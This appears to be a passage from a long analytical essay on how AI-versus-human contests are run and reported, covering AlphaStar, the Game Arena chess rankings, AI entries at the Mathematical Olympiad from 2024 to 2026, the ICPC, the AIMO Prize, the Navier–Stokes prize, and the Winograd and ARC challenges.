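DeepMind answered the critics with a much better test. From July 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's European ranking ladder against people who had agreed to the possibility of facing it. It used a camera view and a tighter limit on actions, which DeepMind had set with professional advice. In October, DeepMind reported in *Nature* that the final version had reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the game's three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

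That result is impressive, but it is a different claim from the one in January. Many professionals are also in the top 0.2%, and the ladder did not establish that AlphaStar could beat the best of them in a long match. Opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, so they played normally but couldn't prepare for it. Later descriptions tend to merge the two tests. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), for instance, says that AlphaStar "rivaled top professional players" and cites the *Nature* paper.

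### Language models: the Game Arena chess event

Game Arena began with a chess exhibition on 5–7 August 2025 between eight general-purpose language models, none built for chess. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), a Chess.com announcement, describes a knockout seeded by preliminary matches and lists the famous players who would commentate. Google owns both Kaggle, which ran the event, and DeepMind, which designed it. Two of the entrants were Google models.

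Each match in the knockout had four main games. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (Pinhata, 2025) reports that all four opening matches ended 4–0 and that xAI's Grok 4 had played the best chess so far. OpenAI's o3 also won 4–0, against Moonshot's Kimi K2. The harness gave each model four attempts to name a legal move, after which it lost the game. Kimi K2 lost every game this way within eight moves, so o3 reached the semi-final on games that reveal little about how well it plays.

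Two days later, o3 beat Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* records that o3 had won every match by that score. The headline of The Independent's *Elon Musk's Grok loses to Sam Altman's OpenAI in AI chess tournament* (2025) presented the final as a contest between the companies' chief executives. Before the final, Musk wrote that xAI had "spent almost no effort on chess", Hiru News reported. Winning did not require strong chess. The Spectator's *LLM chess*, commenting on one of the final's games, notes that the openings often make sense but serious errors appear later.

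The organisers ran many more games outside the exhibition to rank the models. Google had promised more than a hundred games between every pair of models, but the organisers later reported "40+ matches per pairing", according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025). That is still ten times as many as in a knockout match. The longer test gave o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 and Grok 4 a rating of 1395.

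Those estimates allow a rough check on the final. In the Elo system, which chess uses for ratings, a player who is d points stronger should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game. With a gap of 291 points, o3 should score about 0.84 per game, or 3.4 points out of four. It would win all four games at most half the time. So the final picked the stronger player but made the difference look larger than it was. The ranking is not a completely independent check, because Google described the exhibition as a sample from the wider set of matches, but four games could not have had much influence on a total of forty or more.

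A model's chess rating also depends on the set-up in which it plays. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested models in a different set-up and found that only o3, at a low reasoning setting, outperformed the average Chess.com user, who is rated 611. Its scale and settings differ from Game Arena's, so both results can be right. A claim such as "plays chess at 1686" is therefore incomplete without the harness and settings used.

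### Game Arena in 2026

Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings as of February 2026, and described the platform as "independent". The platform has real safeguards. Its operators publish the harnesses and the complete games, so anyone can recount the results. The results have not always favored Google, since none of its models reached the 2025 final. But a recount still relies on Google's choice of games, rules and opponents.

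In the tournament described in the technical report by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, each pair of models played 40 games of chess, 20 with each colour. Gemini 3 Pro was rated 1325 (95% confidence interval 1217 to 1428) and Gemini 3 Flash 1297 (1205 to 1405), so the order of the two is uncertain, which a ranking table does not show. The order reversed when the organisers made the models start from 20 popular openings because they kept choosing the same one. These ratings are not comparable with the human ratings of 2025, because their scale sets the weakest model at zero. The report describes knockout brackets as provided "for public communication" and bases its own analysis on the full set of games.

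The same report clearly shows how rules can affect who wins. In the party game Werewolf, two secret "werewolves" try to eliminate the villagers, who try to identify them through discussion. Before settling on the rules, the organisers had one model, Gemini 3 Pro, play all eight parts in 500 games under each of several versions. The villagers won 73% of games under standard rules, but 57% after the organisers changed how ties were handled, rotated the speaking order and limited how the "doctor" could protect players. The players were identical throughout, so the rules caused the difference, apart from a few percentage points that could be due to chance. A claim that a model is good at detecting deception could therefore depend on rules such as whether the doctor may save the same person twice.

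In November 2026, Plomecka and colleagues, who all work at Google DeepMind or Kaggle, reported on 39 models and 147,015 matches in ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a word-association game. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was clearly first, followed by Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which were too close to separate. When the researchers combined the games in six other ways, at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five each time, so the formula alone is unlikely to have put Google first. The models come from only four companies, all American, whereas the 2025 exhibition had included two from China.

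### Short matches and later play

Defenders of these short matches can argue that later play proved them right, which is largely correct for machines in general. A phone can now beat any grandmaster at chess, but the evidence that machines were stronger took several years to arrive. Champions drew three matches against computers in 2002 and 2003. The program Hydra then beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5.5–0.5 in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 in 2006. Kramnik had received a copy of the program to practise against, so the machine did not have the advantage in preparation that had caused so much resentment in 1997.

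Deep Blue never played another match, so the later chess matches all involved other programs. The draws are weak evidence against Deep Blue because the later programs ran on far slower computers, and the victories are weak evidence in its favour. In Go, an improved AlphaGo won 60 fast online games against professionals around New Year 2017 and beat Ke Jie 3–0 that May. DeepMind later found that a successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat the version that had played Lee Sedol in Seoul 100–0. The later versions were so much stronger that their record is poor evidence about the Seoul version, although its own 4–1 score is better evidence than Deep Blue's one-point win.

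Only OpenAI Five and o3 played many more games in essentially the form in which they had won. Both did well, but OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2. AlphaStar lost its next public game and then earned a different title under different conditions. However, an earlier OpenAI program that beat a leading professional on stage at one-against-one Dota 2 in August 2017 lost to dozens of players soon afterwards, when OpenAI let them try. They won by using tactics that had not come up in its training.

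Public access to a program matters because ordinary opponents may never look for its particular weakness. In 2022 researchers trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a free Go program that plays far above human level. Their program won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into a kind of encirclement that KataGo misjudged. An amateur player, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. Lee Sedol never had a comparable chance to study AlphaGo. KataGo is a different program, but its losses show that a program can beat every champion who plays it normally and still lose to an amateur who has studied it.

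Game Arena's own data show how unreliable short matches are. Plomecka and colleagues took an earlier chess tournament, in which 18 models had played 6,120 games, and tested how well 1,462 of those games could reproduce the tournament's ranking. They recovered the same top five models in only 54.5% of attempts when they divided the games evenly, at nearly ten per pair, but in every attempt when their software gave extra games to closely matched pairs. The August 2025 exhibition used four-game matches, and many pairs never met.

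But longer tests are expensive. The November 2026 ranking cost about $1.4 million at the prices companies charge for their models, even though the software skipped more than 60% of the games in a full schedule. Poker accounted for nearly three-quarters of the cost, because luck affects the results so much that the organisers need thousands of hands to tell which of two players is better.

### From winning a game to general ability

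A match record can establish that a program beat particular opponents at a particular version of a game and, with enough games, how much stronger it was. Organisers usually want to claim more. Google's launch post called games "a robust signal" of a model's general problem-solving intelligence. If so, the best model at one game should do well at the others.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude from the February 2026 results that the models' strength was "not consistent across games". Gemini 3 Pro ranked first at chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten at poker, where it lost money overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked fourth at chess and first at poker. Early readers could easily have missed this inconsistency because Google announced the chess and Werewolf rankings on 2 February but held back the poker ranking for two days, until after the final of a livestreamed tournament. The Decoder's *Gemini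 models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that the two Gemini models held the top places "in all rankings".

Even within poker, rankings depend on the scoring. Grok 4 came third by money won because it took large sums from weak players, especially GPT-5 mini. It had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, so it would have ranked lower by matches won.

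An average over ten games supports a general claim better than one game does, but it still depends on which games the organisers include and which models play them. The poker results in the November ranking stop on 8 October and cover only 28 of the 39 models. Gemini 4 Carbon appeared at the end of October, so it probably took first place overall without having played poker, which had been Gemini 3 Pro's worst game.

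## Contest records: mathematics olympiads and mathematics prizes

Mathematics looks ideal for contests between people and machines because the correctness of a proof, unlike the result of a game, does not depend on the opponent. Organisers still have to decide how long an entrant may work, what tools it may use, who reads the proofs and how many correct ones earn a medal. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), people have argued far more about those decisions than about whether the machines' proofs were right.

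### How the IMO awards marks and medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for students under 20. Its regulations allow each invited country up to six contestants. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems with pen and paper. Each of the six problems is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Contestants must prove their answers, so a correct answer with a gap in the proof may earn very little.

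Team leaders read their own students' scripts and agree on a mark for each with coordinators, who are the IMO's official graders. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a post by a grader at the 2025 contest, lists what goes into that mark: a confidential marking scheme, the leaders' arguments, and discussion with other coordinators and the "captain" of the problem, so that every student loses the same number of points for the same gap. The scheme matters most for incomplete solutions, because any good mathematician can recognise a complete proof without it but would need it to decide whether half a proof deserves two points or three.

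A jury of team leaders sets the medal cut-offs once it knows the scores, aiming to give medals to about half the contestants and gold to about one in twelve. Because many students tie, the jury can't hit those fractions exactly. *IMO medal boundaries* compares several simple formulas with the jury's choices since 1986 and lists the years in which each formula would have misplaced the bronze cut-off.

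The gold cut-off was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. It was 29 again in 2026, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and one British student won gold that year with four complete solutions and one extra point. The same score would have earned silver a year earlier. In 2025, 46 students scored exactly 35 and would have missed gold if the jury had set the cut-off one point higher. Whether an AI system's score counts as a "gold-medal score" therefore depends partly on how the student contestants did that year.

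### The IMO Grand Challenge

In 2019, before any AI system was close to winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a group of researchers proposed rules for awarding one, which they called the IMO Grand Challenge. An entrant would receive the problems and submit its answers in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. It would have the same time as the students and no internet access. Lean had to check each proof within ten minutes, and there would be no partial credit. The system had to be open source, easy for others to run, and public before the first day of the contest.

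These rules would have prevented most of the later disputes. Software would have replaced the graders, and nobody could have quietly adjusted a system to suit the problems once it was public. Setting no limit on computing power was a large omission. Somebody also has to translate the problems into Lean, and entrants who use different translations are not taking quite the same test. The rule on openness did the most to keep companies away, because a company that wanted to keep its best model secret could not win.

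### DeepMind's silver in 2024

Google DeepMind announced in July 2024 that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together reached "silver-medal standard". They solved four of the six olympiad problems and scored 28, one point short of gold. Two mathematicians marked the solutions: Timothy Gowers, a former gold medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected that year's problems.

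The proofs were sound, but the systems worked under much easier conditions than the students did. Experts first translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems then solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others. The Grand Challenge rules would have allowed the translation but not the extra days or the secrecy. DeepMind was open about the time, and AFP (2025) mentioned the two to three days of computation a year later, when it reported the next result.

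### Two scores of 35 in 2025

On Saturday 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The following Monday, Google announced the same result for a version of its Gemini model. Both systems failed problem 6 and scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal, so with one point fewer neither company could have claimed a gold-medal score.

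OpenAI and Google had their proofs marked in different ways. Alexander Wei of OpenAI said three former IMO medallists had graded each proof independently and agreed unanimously on the scores. OpenAI published the proofs, so anyone could check them. A commenter under the coordinator's post read three of the five proofs from each company and expected full marks for all six, but said one of OpenAI's talked "its way around in circles". Google gave its proofs to IMO coordinators. In the company's announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025), IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed the 35 points and said the graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow.

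OpenAI described stricter conditions than Google did. Wei wrote that the model had worked "under the same rules as human contestants", in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. OpenAI also said it had not built the model for the IMO. Google's model also kept to the time limit and used no tools, but Google had trained it on more mathematical material, given it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, and included general hints about IMO problems in its instructions. Willison points out this difference in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Google had better evidence for its marks. OpenAI claimed a fairer comparison with students, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

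### When to announce, and who had officially graded what

OpenAI published its result at about 6 p.m. Australian time on the day of the closing ceremony. In the post *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer grader writes that this was within an hour of the students receiving their medals, and complains that the students deserved the attention for much longer.

The two companies gave different accounts of how long the IMO had asked labs to wait before announcing results. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, and that nobody had asked it to wait longer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the board had originally asked all labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, which collects the exchanges, also quotes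 Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI, who wrote that the companies cooperating with the IMO had met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July.

All three accounts may be true. OpenAI was not part of the official arrangement, so the board member may not have told Brown what the other companies had agreed. Brown said the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to a version of the contest in Lean, which OpenAI declined, and had never offered it a version in ordinary language. Someone involved told Samin that OpenAI could probably have joined if it had asked. Google announced a week before the date Samin gave, but Hassabis said it had permission. The start-up Harmonic, which had produced Lean proofs for five problems, waited until 28 July to announce.

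A rule that binds only the entrants who cooperate gives the others an advantage. OpenAI got the first headlines, while Google had to wait two days to publish a better-checked score. OpenAI didn't break any promise recorded in these accounts.

The rush to publish also affected the graders. The coordinator's post reports that company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops and asked coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. *IMO 2025* describes the same behavior at a dinner for the contestants and attributes it to employees of a company other than the one that had just announced. Neither post names the company.

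Both graders therefore warned against the phrase "officially graded". A coordinator reading proofs on a laptop at a party has no team leader to argue with and no problem captain to consult, and *IMO 2025* calls claims of official grading based on a few individual coordinators "misrepresentations at best". This is a good objection to marks given at a party, but a weaker one to Google's result, which the IMO president confirmed by name. Even so, the coordinator wrote that there had been no formal agreement or set of rules for AI entrants. "Official" therefore meant that people from the IMO had accepted Google's proofs, not that Google had taken part under published rules.

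### What the IMO could not check

Dolinar qualified his confirmation in a statement quoted by Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. He said the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing power used, any human involvement, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. A grader can check that a proof is correct but can't tell from it how many other attempts the company discarded.

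The mathematician Terence Tao, an IMO gold medallist, explained why this matters by imagining changes to the human contest. A team leader might give the students several days for each problem, or rewrite the problems in a more convenient form. The leader might also allow computers, textbooks and internet searches, let all six students work together, or steer them away from dead ends. The leader might submit only the best of the six students' solutions, or withdraw the team without telling anyone if none was good. The students would still have written every solution themselves, but a team that could not reliably win bronze under normal conditions might reliably win gold under some of these.

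Several of Tao's changes match what companies did. In 2024, DeepMind's systems received rewritten problems and extra days to solve them. Google's 2025 model explored several solutions in parallel and combined them, which is roughly what six cooperating students would do. OpenAI said its model worked without tools or the internet but did not say how many attempts it made in parallel. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, made the same point in Scientific American about models that write several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest. She wrote that students would probably score higher too if several of them could work separately and submit only the best answer.

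Tao said he would not comment on any self-reported result unless the entrant had disclosed its method before the contest, which amounts to asking for pre-registration. He added that he was not singling out one company.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but argues that they matter mainly for comparing one model with another. Almost any school student would still score zero with most of the advantages Tao describes, because extra time and teamwork don't help people who have no idea how to begin. This argument convincingly supports the claim that language models had become good at olympiad mathematics, but not the claim that a model had matched a gold medallist under the same rules, because only the companies knew exactly what rules their models had followed.

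Results from public models show how much the set-up could matter. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, gave the 2025 IMO problems to five public models in the same month. None produced a completely correct solution, according to Riehl. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang then used software that made a model repeatedly check and rewrite its own proofs. With this software, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models MathArena had tested, solved five of the six problems. An early version of the work included hints for two of the problems, such as a suggestion to use induction, but the later version did not.

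### Did five easy problems prove much?

Even a fully supervised test would have had another weakness, which was the choice of problems. An IMO paper normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the 2025 paper had only one hard problem, and that this one was too hard to be informative. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress and has built a mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, with OpenAI's money.)

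Epoch AI relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated five of the six 2025 problems at 25 or less, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. He rated problem 6 at 50, a level he calls "brutal" and had given to only two other IMO problems in that period. The students' results agree with that rating. Willison notes that only six of 630 contestants solved the problem completely and only 55 others scored any points on it.

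The results therefore placed the models' ability somewhere between medium and brutal difficulty, a very wide range. Epoch AI saw the five solutions as a sign that models had become more reliable on the kinds of problems they could already sometimes solve. It also thought the failure on problem 6 was not very informative, because a system could be much better than its predecessors and still fail there. On this view, researchers would have learned more from two ordinary hard problems than they did from the gold medal.

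In the companies' defence, writing five complete proofs in a row without losing a point is a real achievement in reliability. Epoch AI is right, though, that a gold medal does not show how difficult the paper was. The easy problems in 2025 helped to push the gold cut-off up to 35, but this adjusted only the number of points required. Solving five easier problems is still not evidence that a system can solve harder ones.

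### The 2026 olympiad

The IMO had firmer arrangements for AI entrants in Shanghai in July 2026. AFP reported that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit within a set time. According to Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, the terms banned human intervention during the test, and the organisers graded the proofs. 网易's *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金，第三题解法让冠军选手直呼优雅* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, adds that the problems arrived in two batches, one after each exam day, that teams returned their answers as PDF files, and that IMO graders from several countries marked them by the normal standards. Neither account gives the time limit.

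Xiaohongshu and Huawei both announced full marks of 42 points. Seven of the 666 students also scored 42. The cut-off for gold was 29, so this time the medal did not depend on a single point.

These arrangements resolved two complaints from 2025. Companies no longer had to look for graders at parties, and a common deadline replaced each company's own account of its timing. But the conditions still differed from the students'. Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, could write and run Python programs, which OpenAI and Google had ruled out the year before. A program can check hundreds of small cases before anyone tries to prove a pattern, while students have to check them by hand. The article on 网易 describes the model as using "only natural language" but later mentions Python, so the phrase seems to mean that the model did not use a formal language such as Lean.

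*AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, describes how the model wrote several candidate proofs, checked them for missing conditions and jumps in logic, revised them, and merged the results of several rounds into one answer. This resembles the case on Tao's list in which a team of students pool their work. It is a sensible way to use a computer, but the resulting score of 42 does not measure the same thing as one teenager's 42.

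| Entrant | Score (gold cut-off) | Time | Tools and help | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 28 (29) | Minutes to three days per problem | Experts translated the problems | Two mathematicians with IMO ties |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 35 (35) | Students' limit, by its own account | No tools or internet | Three former medallists |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 35 (35) | Students' limit, by its own account | No tools; general hints and past solutions | IMO coordinators |
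| Xiaohongshu, 2026 | 42 (29) | Organisers' deadline | Python | IMO graders |

The published terms come from the companies and the press. The IMO's news list (2026) has no item on AI results between mid-May and 24 July, though it covers the closing ceremony, the former contestants who won Fields Medals, and OpenAI's offer of free ChatGPT Pro subscriptions to gold medallists. The announcements name two systems with full marks and none with fewer, but nothing in the reported terms would have stopped a company from withholding a low score. Students don't have that choice, and the British results page shows every team member's marks, including zeros. The 2025 coordinator had already complained about this difference between companies and students.

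A claim to be "first" is hard to check without a list of entrants. The headline of Chen (2026), *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits one company, while AFP reported the same score for two. Xiaohongshu itself made the narrower claim that no large language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official judging.

Other olympiads have handled entry differently. In 2026, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence published rules for a separate track for AI models (IOAI, 2026). It puts all entries, open and proprietary, on one leaderboard, which makes a bad result much harder to hide. But it charges €25,000 for each additional model, lets sponsors enter two free of charge, and allows participating organisations to nominate members of the track's jury, subject to approval. The informatics olympiad's *IC 2025 Jul minutes*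 (IOI, 2025) record a committee discussion about AI companies that had been invited to compete on site after talks about sponsorship. One committee member cited the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning.

People had also begun to announce IMO results without the IMO's involvement. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, wrote on LinkedIn that he had given the 2026 problems to four models and that all four had scored 42. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* reports a test by Cline, a company that makes a coding tool. Two AI models graded the proofs, and a third settled their disagreements. After a first round revealed faults in Cline's own harness, the company fixed them to give every model "its best shot". This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but the IMO did not award the gold in the headline.

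### Contests that a machine can mark

The graders' disputes at the IMO arose because the contest requires written proofs. In programming contests, software does the marking. At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students have five hours to solve a set of problems on one computer. The judging system runs each submitted program on hidden test data and accepts or rejects it. Teams rank by the number of problems solved and then by time, with a 20-minute penalty for each rejected attempt at a problem they eventually solve.

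In September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC finals in Baku, The Decoder reported, while the best human team solved 11 and a Google system solved ten. The judging system accepted 11 of OpenAI's programs at the first attempt and the last one at the ninth, which the score doesn't show. ICPC rules allow resubmission, and human teams do it all the time, so the result is fair under the contest's rules. An IMO contestant gets no such feedback and hands in one script. The score also combines the work of two models, since GPT-5 solved 11 problems and an unreleased model solved the hardest. Machine judging settles whether answers are correct without graders or arguments over partial credit, but it doesn't measure the computing power used.

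The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize controls the conditions much more tightly. XTX Markets, a London trading firm, set it up in 2023 with a $10 million fund, half of it reserved for the first openly shared model to reach IMO gold standard. Smaller "progress" prizes run on Kaggle. Entrants submit their programs, which run without internet access on the same hardware and under the same time limit, on new problems that nobody outside the organisation has seen. Winners have to publish their work. To make this practical, the organisers require whole-number answers, which software can mark instantly, instead of proofs.

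Numina won the first round in 2024 with 29 of 50 problems right. A team from Nvidia won the second in April 2025 with 34 out of 50, on harder problems at roughly the level of national olympiads. Three months later, OpenAI and Google announced gold-medal scores at the IMO, which is harder still. Most of the gap between the prize and IMO results probably came from the conditions. In the second round, a program had five hours on four modest graphics processors for all 50 problems, or an average of six minutes each. The organisers later had OpenAI run a version of its o3 model with a very large amount of computing power on the 50 problems behind the public leaderboard, and the model solved 47.

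A correct numerical answer is weaker evidence of capability than a proof, because a model can reach it by working out small cases and guessing the pattern, without justifying the result. The third round, which opened in November 2025 with more than $2 million in prizes, raised the difficulty towards IMO level and made lucky answers rarer by allowing answers of up to five digits instead of three. For the final ranking, the organisers ran each program twice on the private problems and gave only half credit for a problem it solved once, which makes it harder to win with one lucky run. No IMO entrant has had to show publicly that its model could repeat its score.

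### The Navier–Stokes prize

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. These Millennium Prizes don't limit time, tools, helpers or failed attempts. An entrant needs only a correct proof of the right statement, so almost everything depends on how the organiser worded it.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. If *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity (its resistance to flow) and *f* an outside force, they are

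∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

The first equation is Newton's law for a small piece of fluid, and the second means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth forever or can "blow up", with speeds that become infinite in a finite time.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description and offered four statements, any one of which would earn the prize if proved. Statements A and B say that solutions always stay smooth, A in infinite space and B in a space that repeats at regular intervals. Statements C and D say that smoothness can fail in those two settings. Fefferman set the outside force to zero in A and B, so a proof of smoothness only has to cover fluids with no force acting on them from outside. In C and D, he allowed the solver to choose any smooth force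 that dies away quickly enough.

Allowing an external force makes the task easier, but it is still hard. A mathematician can write down a flow that blows up and then use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it. That force generally becomes infinite along with the flow, which the rules don't allow. The solver has to find a flow whose other terms cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth even when the speed blows up.

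OpenAI published such a result on 8 September 2026. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours and that software has checked the proof. If all of them ran throughout, that is about a century of work for a single agent. At the IMO, that much parallel effort would make any comparison with a student meaningless. Here the theorem is true however many attempts failed, so the effort matters only to someone claiming that a particular model can solve problems of this kind. That person would need to know how many other such problems the agents had tried.

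OpenAI's September proof solved the problem as officially described, because Fefferman's wording had allowed an outside force for 26 years. But it left open the more natural question of whether a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic settled that question on 20 November with a heavily AI-assisted proof that such a fluid can blow up. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) discusses this proof and a similar one by Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check. Because zero counts as a smooth force, the unforced Navier–Stokes proof also meets the prize's more generous condition. A headline such as "AI solves Navier–Stokes" was correct under the prize rules in September,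 and ten weeks later it was also correct for a fluid with no outside force.

The two groups disagree about credit. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Live Science and KDnuggets, in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026), both report that Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, and that the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. A proof checker can't help here, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could settle the dispute, such as training data, prompt logs and internal messages.

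The Clay Institute's procedure is slower than any olympiad's. Under its rules, a solution must appear in a recognised publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians in general must have accepted it. The institute's scientific advisory board considers an award only after these conditions are met. Posting a proof online does not start the two years. Even if a journal had published OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, the institute could not have awarded the prize before September 2028.

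Two years is much longer than anyone needs to confirm that a computer-checked proof is correct. The delay is more useful for deciding who deserves the money. Under the rules, the board must consider whether a solution depends crucially on ideas that someone else published earlier, and it may include that person in the award. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not published their ideas by September, so the clause may not help them with the forced result. Grigori Perelman, the only person to have won a Millennium Prize before 2026, finished posting his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2003. The institute awarded him the prize in 2010, and he turned it down, partly because he thought the mathematician Richard Hamilton deserved as much credit.

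## Contest records: prizes for abstract reasoning

Prizes for abstract reasoning use questions that most people can answer without preparation but that programs get wrong, unlike olympiad problems, which students train for years to solve. The organisers want to know whether a program can work out something new, so they have to write fresh questions, keep them secret and decide how many correct answers count as a pass.

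### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque suggested the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011. According to the website Commonsense Reasoning, four other researchers developed it and the speech-technology company Nuance sponsored it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results*, Charlie Ortiz of Nuance recalls that the Turing test had known problems and that researchers studying common sense had no challenge problem of their own.

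A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. People see this at once because they know how councils and protesters behave. A program has to pick one of the possible answers, so it can't change the subject, as Eugene Goostman did in London, and nobody has to judge how human it seems.

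Under the *Updated Winograd Schema Challenge Contest Rules*, the $25,000 grand prize required a score of 90% in each of two rounds, and three small prizes were open to programs that scored above 65% in the first. The organisers tested 197 questions on 21 people, whose answers matched the intended ones 91% of the time (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016, *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*). The organisers then picked 120 questions on which people reliably agreed, so the 90% threshold was probably a little below human performance on the contest itself.

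The Winograd schema contest took place on 11 July 2016 at an AI conference, with four contestants. The first round had 60 pronoun problems taken from ordinary prose. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* reports that the best entrant, Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, got 58% right, which was too low even for a small prize. The organisers cancelled the second round, which contained the Winograd schemas, so no program attempted them.

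One entrant complains in *Winograd Schema Challenge 2016 results* (2019) that the organisers postponed the contest twice and changed the rules and format three weeks before the deadline for postal entries. The entrant had practised on the official schemas and then faced sentences of a different kind. The late changes could have lost an entrant some points, but they are unlikely to explain the 32-percentage-point gap between the best score and the threshold.

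The organisers offered the contest again in 2018, but Nuance later stopped sponsoring it and the prize lapsed. In June 2018, a group of language models scored 63.7% on the 273 published schemas, according to the encyclopaedia article *Winograd Schema Challenge*. By 2019, systems built on larger language models and trained further on similar problems were scoring above 90%. These scores reached the threshold but did not meet the contest's conditions, because the 273 schemas had been online for years and the contest would have used new ones. Researchers disagreed about whether the models understood the sentences or had learned which words tend to go together.

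### An ARC task

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Its tasks use coloured grids instead of sentences, so a program gains little from having read a great deal. Each task has a few demonstration pairs that show an input grid and the output it should produce, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The grids can have up to 30 rows and columns and ten colours. In this small invented example, each number stands for a colour and 0 for an empty cell:

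```
Demonstration 1         Demonstration 2         Test

0 2 0      0 0 0        5 0 0      0 0 0        0 4 0      ? ? ?
0 0 0  ->  0 0 0        0 0 3  ->  0 0 0        0 4 0  ->  ? ? ?
0 0 0      0 2 0        0 0 0      5 0 3        7 0 0      ? ? ?
```

The first demonstration fits the rule "turn the grid upside down", but the second excludes it, because a flip would have left the 3 in the middle row. Most people will conclude that coloured cells fall until something stops them. The two 4s should then stack, making the answer, from top to bottom, 0 0 0, 0 4 0, 7 4 0. But another rule, "move every colour to the bottom row", also fits both demonstrations and would leave only one 4. The solver may submit two answers for each test input, which helps with ambiguities like this one. An answer earns credit only if every cell is right.

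### Two ways to get a score

Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize in 2024. Researchers compete for its prize money on Kaggle, while ARC Prize separately tests commercial models itself and lists their scores on a leaderboard. Most confusion about its results comes from mixing up these two kinds of testing.

| | Kaggle competition | Leaderboard for commercial models |
|---|---|---|
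| Tasks that decide the result | Private set | Semi-private set |
| Computing allowed (ARC-AGI-2) | About $50 for 120 tasks | Up to $10,000 a run |
| Internet | None | Needed to reach the provider's model |
| Code | Open source | May stay secret |
| Reward | Prize money | A verified score |

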